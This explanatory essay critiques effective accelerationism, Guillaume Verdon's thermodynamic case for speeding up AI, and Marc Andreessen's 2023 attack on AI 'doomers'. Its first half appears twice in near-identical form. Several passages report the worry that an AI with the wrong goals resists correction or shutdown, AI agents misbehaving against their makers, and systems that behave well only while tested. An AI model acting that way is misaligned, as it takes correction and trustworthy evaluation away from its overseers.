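# Accelerationist attacks on AI doomers: Andreessen, e/acc and the "decel" label

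## Doomers, accelerationists and the physics behind e/acc

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and whose supporters want AI and energy use to grow as fast as possible. Its chief opponents are people who think advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. "Doomer" is the common, usually hostile, label for them. Researchers who share the worry speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe.

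Doomers worry because developers train AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out the behaviour by hand, and so cannot be sure what goals a system has picked up. A system can reach most goals more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources. One with the wrong goals and far more ability than its makers would therefore have reason to resist correction, and doomers doubt that anyone would get a second try.

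For years this was the concern of a small circle around the internet forum LessWrong and part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it a public dispute. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if the labs refused. More than a thousand people signed at first, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI".

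"Decel", short for decelerationist, is the e/acc insult for anyone who wants to slow or restrict AI. The label covers people who agree on very little. Pause campaigners want to temporarily halt work on the most powerful systems. Most regulators want AI on the market, under rules. Many effective altruists fund safety research or work inside AI companies. Degrowth advocates want rich economies to produce and consume less and may have no opinion about AI, but the e/acc founder's slogan "degrowth is death" groups them with the rest. An objection to one group's position therefore may not apply to another's. If a worldwide ban would need a world government, that is a reason to oppose a ban but not to oppose required safety testing.

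### Where e/acc came from

Accelerationism is the view that people should deliberately speed up technological and market change. The word has a history in philosophy, especially in the work of the British writer Nick Land, and a separate one on the far right, where some use it to mean hastening social collapse. E/acc borrows from Land, and its name parodies effective altruism. A Twitter account called "Beff Jezos" announced it in May 2022. In December 2023, Forbes identified the person behind the account as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

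Verdon gave his own account of the origins in a long interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, in July 2026. He said he had felt watched at Google and wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his rank. He had also noticed that the platform's algorithm drives opinion on any subject towards two extremes. So he took the extreme opposite the prevailing one, even when his own views lay in between, and played a character who could post a hundred times a day. This is one reason not to infer the movement's doctrine from its insults. The doctrine is in a longer text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which he wrote with another pseudonymous author, "bayeslord", in July 2022, just before his chip company Extropic took up all his time.

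### The argument of the notes

The notes begin with a theory about matter from the physicist Jeremy England. He proposed that when an outside source keeps pumping energy into a collection of particles, the particles tend to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and shedding it as heat. He called this dissipative adaptation. Verdon and bayeslord take it to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can still do work) and converts it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to do work).

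The notes treat everything else as an instance of the same process. Living things copy themselves because more copies capture more energy. Intelligence does what evolution does, but faster, by finding patterns that lead to resources. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" that compete, and capitalism is itself a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. The notes call the end point of this development the technocapital singularity.

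According to the notes, officials who steer society from the top rely on crude models of what an intervention will do. Society is chaotic, they see only part of it, and information decays on its way up to them. Anyone who corrupts the people at the top corrupts the whole structure. To make their job manageable, officials also suppress variance, the range of things people and firms are trying, and a society without variance cannot adapt when conditions change. On this view, the right response to a new technology is to let the market find its uses. Restricting AI, which the notes associate with the "anti-AGI factions of EA", would slow the process that produced everything of value so far.

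The e/acc notes say openly that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that some of its members, including Beff, consider themselves post-humanists. The notes argue that intelligence will have to move into something other than bodies to spread to the stars. They also claim, without evidence, that unconscious "zombie" machines would not inherit the universe, because they would lose out to conscious minds in evolution. The notes thus partly accept the outcome doomers dread, the replacement of human beings, and dispute only whether it would be bad. However, both founders have also said repeatedly that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, as The New Atlantis reports; bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering".

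The case against central control is the best part of the notes, and it does not depend on thermodynamics. Economists have long argued that planners lack the knowledge that is spread across many people and reflected in prices, and a reader can accept that argument without accepting the rest of the notes. But Verdon and bayeslord want to base the case for markets on a law of nature, which would be a stronger claim, and they look for that law in biology and physics.

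### What Fisher's theorem says about variance

The biological support is the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the notes' wording, average fitness in a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.

For example, a population might be split equally between two types, one leaving 1.2 offspring per head and the other 0.8. Mean fitness is 1.0, and since each type lies 0.2 from the mean, the variance is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. After one generation, the first type's share has grown from 0.5 to 0.6 and the second's has shrunk to 0.4. Mean fitness is now 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, an increase exactly equal to the variance.

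The sum does not depend on what the types are. "Fitness" here means the rate at which something spreads. The types could be two crop varieties or two strains of influenza, and with influenza, a rise in mean fitness is bad for everyone who can catch it. A firm that grows because its product is addictive also has high fitness in this sense.

In the example's second generation, the variance falls to 0.0384 and the mean rises by slightly less than before, to about 1.077. The mean keeps rising towards 1.2, where one type makes up the whole population and the variance is zero. Selection depends on variance but also uses it up, so new variety has to come from somewhere else, which in biology means mutation and similar processes. Applied to markets, the theorem does not show that competition left alone will stay diverse, and it is at least as good an argument for worrying about monopoly.

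Fisher's result is narrower than the version in the notes. It concerns the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part that parents pass on reliably through the separate effects of their genes. It gives only the change in mean fitness that selection produces by altering gene frequencies, with the environment and the effects of the genes held fixed. Mean fitness can still fall overall if the climate shifts, competitors improve or the population becomes overcrowded. The two-type example meets these conditions by construction, since offspring copy their parents exactly and nothing else changes. Companies and policies do not copy themselves this exactly, and the whole complaint in the notes is that their environment never stops changing.

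### What England's physics supports

The physical claim needs more care, because there is a sound result underneath it. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) sets out the relation on which England builds:

P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(Q / kT)

Q is the heat the path releases into the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. A path that releases 10 kT of heat is exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as the same path run backwards. Billiard balls slow down on the cloth and never get their speed back for the same reason, though the numbers are far larger. The "exponentially" in the notes comes from this relation. But the relation compares a path with its own reversal, so it doesn't show that a path that absorbs a lot of work is more likely than a different path from the same starting point. The 2022 paper calls dissipative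 adaptation "still somewhat controversial" on this point.

To compare two end states, England has to compare one such relation with another. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong essay that finds no mistake in his derivation, lists four factors that determine which end state is likelier: how close each is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the process could reverse itself, how much work it dissipates on average, and how consistently it does so across the possible routes. E/acc relies on average dissipation alone, but any of the other factors can outweigh it, and nobody can calculate them for a system as complicated as a planet.

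In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), England and his colleagues claimed that driven systems should tend to pass through states that reliably absorb and dissipate energy, given the particular drive they experience. They stressed that the argument did not rely on self-replication or natural selection. This is an interesting idea about how order might arise before there was anything to copy, but it does not amount to a forecast about capitalism. In 2015, in a passage that a reader posted under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, England warned that the likeliest result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", so one cannot assume that dissipation always increases.

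The theory also applies only to systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and have work done on them by an outside force. The Earth meets both conditions, with sunlight as the force, but as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole does not, because nothing outside drives it. Even on Earth, life accounts for little of the dissipation, since sunlight turns into heat whether it strikes bare soil or a leaf. Mercury, which is smaller but closer to the Sun, takes in and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth, and it is lifeless. One commenter objected that the essay draws the system's boundaries too widely. If the system were a patch of empty air, something that grew into it and caught the light would dissipate more than the air did. That seems right, and it supports the principle locally, but it doesn't show that life will spread to the stars.

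The entropy measure fails badly at the scale of the cosmos. Black holes hold vastly more entropy than all the stars, so anyone who wanted to serve the universe by making entropy should throw things into them. The essay describes a hypothetical civilisation that uses the entire output of the Milky Way and prevents two modest black holes from merging near an inhabited system. Preventing that merger averts more entropy than the civilisation would produce in three trillion years.

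Verdon's current formulation avoids this problem. With Hsu, he measured progress by the free energy a civilisation captures and uses for its own upkeep and growth, on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use. Matter falling into a black hole captures no free energy, so it doesn't count as progress. But he has now picked the measure because it tracks what he values, and the equations no longer single it out.

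Accelerationism is about speed, but thermodynamics gives only the direction of a change, not how fast it happens. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, yet diamonds last because the energy barrier to becoming graphite is so high. If nature did tend towards larger and cleverer civilisations, one that spent an extra thirty years getting AI right would fit that tendency as well as one that hurried.

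### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics were entirely correct, it would only describe what tends to happen, while the notes are a call to help it happen. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts alone cannot establish what is good without a premise about what is valuable. The LessWrong essay's example is infant death, which was also natural, but which people did not feel bound to accept. Another of its arguments is that someone thrown from an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity, so if humanity can choose whether to accelerate, the "will of the universe" cannot be very strong.

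E/acc has offered two answers. One comes from a thread preserved on a discussion site under the heading *For people who don't want to go to twitter, heres the thread*. Its author admits to "purposefully misconstruing" the word "ought" to mean "probable", but then makes a more serious suggestion, that values come from culture, cultures compete, and the values that survive will be those that help their holders grow. In the long run, what people think right and what thermodynamics favours will converge. That may be true, but it only predicts which values will win, and a conquering army's values can win without being right. Critics in the same discussion replied that the argument reduces morality to "might makes right", and I can't find a more charitable reading of it as it stands.

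## Doomers, accelerationists and the physics behind e/acc

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that began in 2022. Its supporters want AI and energy use to grow as fast as possible. Their chief opponents think advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity, and are commonly called "doomers", a label that is usually hostile. Researchers who share this worry speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe.

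Doomers worry that developers cannot be sure what goals an AI system has picked up, because they train it on data and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour by hand. A system can reach most goals more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources. A system with the wrong goals and far more ability than its makers would therefore have reason to resist correction, and doomers doubt that anyone would get a second try.

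For years this concerned only a small circle around the internet forum LessWrong and part of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It became a public dispute after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if they refused. More than a thousand people initially signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI".

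"Decel", short for decelerationist, is the e/acc insult for anyone who wants to slow or restrict AI. It covers people who agree on very little. Pause campaigners want to halt work on the most powerful systems for a time. Most regulators want AI on the market, but under rules. Many effective altruists fund safety research or work inside AI companies. Degrowth advocates want rich economies to produce and consume less, and may have no opinion about AI, but e/acc targets them too, with the slogan "degrowth is death". Because the label covers such different positions, an argument against one may not apply to another. If a worldwide ban would need a world government, for example, that is a reason to oppose a ban but not a rule about safety testing.

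### Where e/acc came from

Accelerationism is the view that people should deliberately speed up technological and market change. The word has a history in philosophy, mainly in the work of the British writer Nick Land, and a separate one on the far right, where some use it to mean hastening social collapse. E/acc borrows from Land, and its name parodies effective altruism. A Twitter account called "Beff Jezos" announced it in May 2022. In December 2023, Forbes identified the man behind the account as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

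Verdon described the origins in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a long interview with the physicist Steve Hsu in July 2026. He said he had felt watched at Google and wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his rank. He had also noticed that the platform's algorithm drove opinion on any subject towards two extremes. So he took the extreme opposite the prevailing one, even where his own views might lie somewhere between, and played a character who could post a hundred times a day. That is a reason not to infer the movement's doctrine from its insults. The doctrine is in a longer text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which he wrote in July 2022 with another pseudonymous author, "bayeslord", around the time he was founding his chip company, Extropic.

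### The argument of the notes

The notes begin with an idea about matter from the physicist Jeremy England. He had proposed that when an outside source keeps pumping energy into a collection of particles, the particles tend to fall into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and shedding it as heat. He called this dissipative adaptation. Verdon and bayeslord take it to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can still do work) and converts it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to do any).

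The notes treat everything else as an instance of the same process. Living things copy themselves because more copies capture more energy. Intelligence does quickly what evolution does slowly, by finding patterns that lead to resources. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" that compete, and capitalism is itself a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. The notes call the far end of this development the technocapital singularity.

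The notes then turn to politics, arguing that officials who steer from the top rely on crude models of what an intervention will do, because society is chaotic, they see only part of it, and information decays on its way up to them. If someone corrupts the people at the top, the whole structure is corrupted too. To make their job manageable, officials also suppress variance, the spread of different things that people and firms are trying, and a society without variance cannot adapt when conditions change. The notes conclude that the market should be left to find uses for a new technology, and that restricting AI, which they associate with the "anti-AGI factions of EA", slows the whole process down.

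The e/acc notes say the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that some members, including Beff, consider themselves post-humanists. According to the notes, intelligence will have to move into something other than living bodies to spread to the stars. In response to the fear that unconscious machines might inherit the universe, the notes claim, without evidence, that such "zombie" minds would lose out to conscious ones in the evolutionary contest. The notes partly accept the outcome doomers dread, the replacement of human beings, and dispute only whether it would be bad. However, The New Atlantis reports that both founders have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord called valuable "reliability engineering".

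The case against central control is the best part of the notes, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Economists have long argued that planners lack the scattered knowledge that prices reflect, and a reader can accept that argument without accepting the rest of the notes. But Verdon and bayeslord want to base the case for markets on a law of nature, which they look for in biology and physics.

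### What Fisher's theorem says about variance

The biological support is the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the notes' wording, average fitness in a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.

For example, if two equally common types leave 1.2 and 0.8 offspring per head, mean fitness is 1.0. Each type lies 0.2 from the mean, so the variance is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. After one generation, the fitter type's share has grown from 0.5 to 0.6 and the other's has shrunk to 0.4. The new mean is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, an increase of 0.04, which equals the variance.

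"Fitness" here means the rate at which something spreads, and the calculation is the same whatever the types are. They could be two crop varieties or two strains of influenza. With influenza, the rise in mean fitness is bad for everyone who can catch it. A firm that grows because its product is addictive also has high fitness in this sense.

In the example's second generation, the variance falls to 0.0384 and the mean rises by a little less than before, to about 1.077. The mean keeps rising towards 1.2, where one type makes up the whole population and the variance is zero. Selection uses up variance, so new variety has to come from somewhere else, which in biology is mutation. Applied to markets, the theorem gives no assurance that competition left alone will stay diverse, and it is at least as good an argument for worrying about monopoly as for leaving markets alone.

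Fisher's result is narrower than the version in the notes. It relates the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part that parents pass on reliably through the separate effects of their genes, to only one part of the change in mean fitness. That part is the change selection produces by altering gene frequencies while the environment and the effects of the genes stay fixed. Mean fitness can still fall overall if the climate shifts, competitors improve, or the population becomes overcrowded. The two-type example meets Fisher's conditions because it assumes that offspring copy their parents exactly and nothing else changes. Companies and policies do not reproduce this exactly, and the notes' whole complaint is that their environment keeps changing.

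### What England's physics supports

The physical claim needs more care, because there is a sound result underneath it. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) sets out the relation on which England builds:

P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(Q / kT)

Q is the heat the path releases into the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. A path that releases 10 kT of heat is exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as the same path run backwards. Billiard balls slow down on the cloth and never regain their speed for the same reason, though the numbers are far larger. The "exponentially" in the notes comes from this relation. But the relation compares a path only with its own reversal, so it doesn't show that a path which absorbs a lot of work is more likely than a quite different path from the same starting point. The 2022 paper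 calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial".

To find which of two end states is likelier, England has to compare two such relations. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong essay that finds no mistake in his derivation, lists four factors that determine the result: how near each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the process could reverse, how much work it dissipates on average, and how consistently it does so across the possible routes. E/acc relies on average dissipation alone, but the other factors can outweigh it, and nobody can calculate them for a system as complicated as a planet.

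England and his colleagues argued in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) that driven systems should tend to pass through states that reliably absorb and dissipate energy from the particular drive they experience. They stressed that the argument made no use of self-replication or natural selection. This is an interesting idea about how order might arise before there was anything to copy, but it is not a forecast about capitalism. In a 2015 passage that a reader posted under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, England warned that one cannot assume dissipation always increases, because sometimes the most likely result is "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

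The theory also requires that the system exchange heat with its surroundings and that an outside force do work on it. The Earth meets both conditions because sunlight drives it, but the universe as a whole does not, since nothing outside drives it, so far as anyone knows. Even on Earth, life accounts for little of the dissipation. Sunlight turns into heat whether it strikes bare soil or a leaf. Mercury is lifeless, yet it absorbs and emits roughly as much solar energy as the Earth because it is smaller but closer to the Sun. One commenter objected that the result depends on where the boundary is drawn. If the system is a patch of empty air, anything that arose there and caught the light would dissipate more than the air did. That seems right, and it means the principle can hold locally, but it doesn't show that life will spread to the stars.

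The entropy measure fails badly at cosmic scale. Black holes hold vastly more entropy than all the stars, so anyone who wanted to serve the universe by producing entropy should throw things into them. In a comment below the essay, its author imagines a civilisation that uses the entire energy output of the Milky Way and prevents two modest black holes from merging near an inhabited system. That would avert more entropy than the civilisation would produce in three trillion years.

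This example does not count against Verdon's current formulation. With Hsu, he measured progress by the free energy a civilisation captures and uses for its own upkeep and growth, on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use. Matter that falls into a black hole captures none. But the equations no longer determine the measure, which Verdon has picked because it tracks what he values.

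Accelerationism is about speed, but thermodynamics gives the direction of a change, not its speed. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, yet diamonds last because the energy barrier between the two is so high. If nature did tend towards larger and cleverer civilisations, one that spent an extra thirty years getting AI right would fit that tendency as well as one that hurried.

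### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics were entirely correct, it would only describe what tends to happen, whereas the notes call on people to help it along. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that purely factual premises cannot yield a conclusion about what is good; at least one premise must be a value judgement. Infant death was also natural, the LessWrong essay notes, and people did not feel bound to accept it. The essay also argues that the "will of the universe" cannot be very strong if humanity can choose whether to accelerate, since someone thrown from an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity.

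One e/acc answer is in a thread that a discussion site preserved under the heading *For people who don't want to go to twitter, heres the thread*. The writer admits to "purposefully misconstruing" the word "ought" to mean "probable", but then suggests more seriously that values come from culture, that cultures compete, and that the values that survive will be those that help their holders grow. In the long run, on this view, what people think right and what thermodynamics favours will converge. That may be true, but it only predicts which values will win, and those could be a conquering army's. A critic in the same discussion called the argument a new version of "might makes right", and nothing in the thread rules out that reading.

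Verdon made another argument in 2026. He described effective altruists as wanting more pleasure and less suffering, and told Hsu that pain is only the body's rough signal that it may be about to die. Instead of relying on this noisy signal, he proposed maximising what it estimates, persistence, which physics can measure. He compared people who find this inhuman to those who yelled at Galileo. His account of why animals evolved to feel pain is reasonable, but it does not show that pain matters only as a signal. Under his theory, the agony of a patient with a harmless condition would not count. The claim that persistence is good is still a value judgement that Verdon has to supply himself.

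That value does not obviously favour haste either. Verdon says he wants to maximise the "coherence time of civilization". By that standard, extinction is about the worst possible outcome, and even a small chance of it could justify considerable delay. He thinks standing still is deadlier, and gives the example of an asteroid that a stagnant civilisation could not deflect. That is a fair point, but it makes the dispute about the odds of different disasters over different periods, and thermodynamics does not provide those odds.

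### Verdon's case in 2026

Much of the interview is about the doomers themselves. Some of it is mockery, as when Verdon was asked what he tells a worried person at a party and joked about anxiety disorders. His serious charge is that doomers bring about what they fear. He calls this "hyperstition", a word from Land's circle for a belief that makes itself true. He argues that people steer towards the future they picture, so a community that pictures doom makes it more likely, and would make it less likely by thinking about something else.

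Parts of this argument are plausible. Scientists who study dangerous viruses can let one escape. Verdon says Anthropic did something similar when it trained models for cybersecurity and then ran into trouble with the US administration over them. He also argues that vivid talk of a machine that could do anything gave the founders of AI laboratories the idea of what to build and attracted talented recruits. His interviewers told him that some people in the safety community say the same with regret. But in each case the danger comes from doing the research or building the model. Verdon wants that work to continue, and it would continue even if the people worried about AI stopped talking about it.

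He says doomers project human greed onto systems that have "little to no interest in self-persistence" and that start up, do a bit of work and shut down. He allows that if this changes, the systems may want to persist, and people who threaten to unplug them could provoke a war, which is close to what doomers predict. His claim that machines have little interest in persisting is also hard to reconcile with his own physics, in which every system tries to maximise its persistence and grows more intelligent in order to do so.

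The argument about power is stronger. Hsu suggested that stopping dangerous AI everywhere would require someone to control every country, since a single holdout such as Singapore could continue and win. Verdon agreed, and said the control would have to cover "every ounce of compute". He argued that this would attract people who want power for its own sake, and that they would end up with the only advanced AI and could use it to manufacture public consent to anything. Good intentions at the start would not prevent this. He called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a good person who could still lose his company to worse people. Verdon would instead spread capability through open-source models and rival laboratories, with something like a constitutional right to own computing power.

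This argument does not depend on anybody's motives, though Verdon mixes it with claims about a "parasitic class" and self-interested bosses behind sincere doomers. He acknowledges that he has interests of his own, since Extropic is developing hardware for AI. The argument is strongest against a permanent worldwide ban and much weaker against the six-month pause and the audits in the 2023 letter. He objects to an agreed pause with China for a different reason, which is that both governments would cheat because the gains are too large.

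Hsu also put the doomers' best reply to Verdon. He said they would accept as much variance as they could get, provided the risk of disaster for humanity stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because the extreme outcomes are also where the great innovations come from. Yet societies often make such trades. They let airlines compete while grounding unsafe aircraft, and fund virology while tightly restricting access to smallpox. It is unclear whether anyone could do the same for AI without giving up too much, and a general appeal to variance does not settle the question.

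Verdon's views on government have changed since 2022. He told John Greer, a documentary maker who questioned him after Hsu did, that he used to want pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is necessary, with a few broad rules from the top and the details left to companies. He could imagine some regulation of AI, but prefers none until people understand how the technology works. Pause campaigners give the same reason for wanting to wait before developing AI further.

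## Andreessen's June 2023 essay and the charge that AI risk is a cult

Marc Andreessen reached conclusions much like Verdon's without the physics. He co-created the Mosaic web browser as a student and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies. On 6 June 2023, a week after laboratory leaders signed the statement on extinction, he published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on the firm's website (Andreessen, 2023). In it he promised every child an AI tutor and every worker higher wages, and called the fear of AI a moral panic. The next day, Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, described it as a 7,000-word manifesto against "doomers".

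Andreessen uses "doomer" loosely, for people who worry about misinformation or lost jobs as well as those who worry about extinction. He answers those who fear extinction with some arguments about software and others about their character. He mixes the two kinds of argument, but they need different replies.

### Whether software can have goals

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that animals want things because billions of years of evolution primed them to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He concludes that "it doesn't have goals" and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

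Andreessen is right that nobody should assume a machine will have an animal's fear of death or appetite for dominance. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, does not rely on either. Yudkowsky, who had been warning the industry for some twenty years, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that the danger came from powerful systems that "optimize hard" for some outcome, whether or not they were conscious. A chess program will take an opponent's queen even though it is not alive and does not care about winning. The argument about extinction requires an AI to have goals only in the sense that it chooses actions based on where they lead.

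Training, like evolution, can produce such behaviour, which is why doomers worry about the goals a system may pick up from it. Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster assumes what he needs to prove, because a toaster doesn't choose actions. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, singles out his sentence about AI not wanting anything for its "questionable assumptions".

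His claim that people control AI has a similar problem, because doomers are asking whether that control will last. Engineers built and ran the Chernobyl reactor, and it melted down although none of them wanted it to. Andreessen expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", which would make even an ordinary fault very serious. In August 2025, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) still presented AI as "best understood as code". In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its own agents misbehaved. These cases are evidence that software can act against its makers' wishes without being alive, though not that it would kill anyone.

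### What would count as evidence

Andreessen also argues that the doomers' position is unscientific. He asks what hypothesis they are testing, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know danger was near. He says they mostly answer, "You can't prove it won't happen!"

This is the better argument, because people who want governments to halt an industry should be able to say what evidence would change their minds. Yudkowsky even strengthens Andreessen's case by conceding in his article that nobody can calculate the dangerous thresholds in advance and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

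Nobody can test the extinction claim directly, because nobody would survive a positive result. But it depends on smaller claims that researchers can test, such as whether a system trained towards one aim pursues another in unfamiliar conditions, and whether it evades correction. If much more capable systems kept passing such tests, and researchers understood them well enough to explain why, a reasonable doomer should worry less. However, a system that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts, so good results are weaker evidence than bad ones. This makes the doomers' hypothesis hard to test, so they should hold it with less confidence.

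Even if nobody can test the doomers' forecast, that does not make Andreessen's opposite forecast true, and his is no easier to test. He says flatly that AI will not come to life and kill us, because software is not alive, and no experiment could change that premise. He also does not ask for a falsifying test when he warns about China, whose possible dominance he calls "the single greatest risk of AI".

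### What Andreessen concedes

Andreessen accepts one common fear, writing that there is "no question" AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He opposes a ban because, he argues, AI is only mathematics and code, already available in free courses and open-source programs. Like Verdon, he thinks enforcing a ban would require control of every computer. He would instead prosecute crimes under existing laws and use AI for cyberdefence and biological defence.

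Prosecution is a reasonable response to fraud but a poor one to an engineered pandemic, because any arrest would come after people had died. Andreessen recognizes this, since he puts prevention first. His plan therefore depends on defenders keeping pace with attackers. That may happen, and he is confident it will, but he gives no evidence.

Andreessen wants the United States and its allies to develop AI as fast as they can so that China, an authoritarian state, does not set the terms for everyone else. This is a serious argument against the United States pausing alone, but a much weaker one against limits that bind both countries. It also means that he and the doomers agree about how much power AI may confer, but disagree about whether people will keep control of it.

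### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen bases his account of the people involved on a model from Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Yandle, an economist then at the US Federal Trade Commission, had noticed while reviewing regulations that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared that economists would get rid of them. His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. Andreessen instead uses the example of national Prohibition in the 1920s, when bootleggers made fortunes after legal sales ended.

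Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle stressed that a lasting rule usually needs both groups, because neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. He also pointed out that bootleggers care about the details. They would back a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. In 1977 Congress required expensive scrubbers on all new coal-fired power stations, including those that burned cleaner coal. Producers of dirty coal, who would otherwise have lost business, were delighted, and most environmental groups celebrated too. The pollution was real even though these producers gained from the rule. Yandle's model explains why a rule takes the form it does, but it can't be used to determine whether the danger behind the rule exists.

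In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from start-ups and open-source competitors. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reported that he made the same complaint about big companies a month later.

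Andreessen claims both that the people giving the warnings do not believe them and that the rules they want will help big firms even if they do. The second claim doesn't depend on the first, and he says himself that bootleggers can exploit Baptists who are right.

Rules proposed sincerely could still help big firms. Suppose every AI developer had to pay $5 million a year for a safety audit. That is 0.05% of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion, and half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. The audit might still be worth having, and lawmakers could exempt small developers, which would give them the advantage instead.

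Andreessen's historical example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. He says reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. This does not show that the law caused their growth. Some of it came from takeovers before the Act existed, such as JPMorgan Chase's purchase of Washington Mutual in 2008. To show that the law was responsible, Andreessen would need an estimate of how large the banks would have become under the old rules.

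Andreessen questions the sincerity of people who build AI while warning about it. He repeats a remark he attributes to John von Neumann: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He advises readers to watch what these people do and ignore what they say. The gap between their words and their conduct does need explaining, but Yudkowsky, who has no wish to excuse them, gives a different explanation in TIME. He writes that many researchers think catastrophe is coming but also think others would carry on if they resigned. That reasoning may be self-serving, but people can sincerely believe it.

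Andreessen says that AI safety researchers and ethicists "are paid to be doomers". A salary is a reason to check someone's argument carefully, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave to support the charge and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI as well as its dangers.

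The model applies just as well to people who oppose rules, and the working paper *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) extends it to deregulation. In AI, the Baptists would be sincere believers in open-source software and free markets, and the bootleggers would be investors whose companies would save money without the rules. Andreessen ends his essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. If readers should discount what paid safety researchers say, they should also discount what he says, and they would then have to judge both sides by their arguments.

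### The cult charge and the airstrikes

Andreessen directs his harshest charge at people he thinks are sincere. He writes that AI risk "has developed into a cult" and notes that California was already known for Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society and reward a devoted few, and inserts AI into it. The upheaval becomes the arrival of AI, and the reward becomes the satisfaction of having been right.

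A fair version of the cult charge is that people in a close group can repeat one another's estimates until they sound like independent evidence. Much early work on AI risk came from a small community in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members often worked and socialised together. An outsider should therefore give little weight to agreement within that community and look for people elsewhere who have reached the same view.

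None of that shows whether the view is true. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objected that Andreessen set out to answer that question and called people names instead. The definition is also loose enough to fit Andreessen, who expects AI to transform society, imagines a "material utopia", and calls the engineers building AI "heroes, every one".

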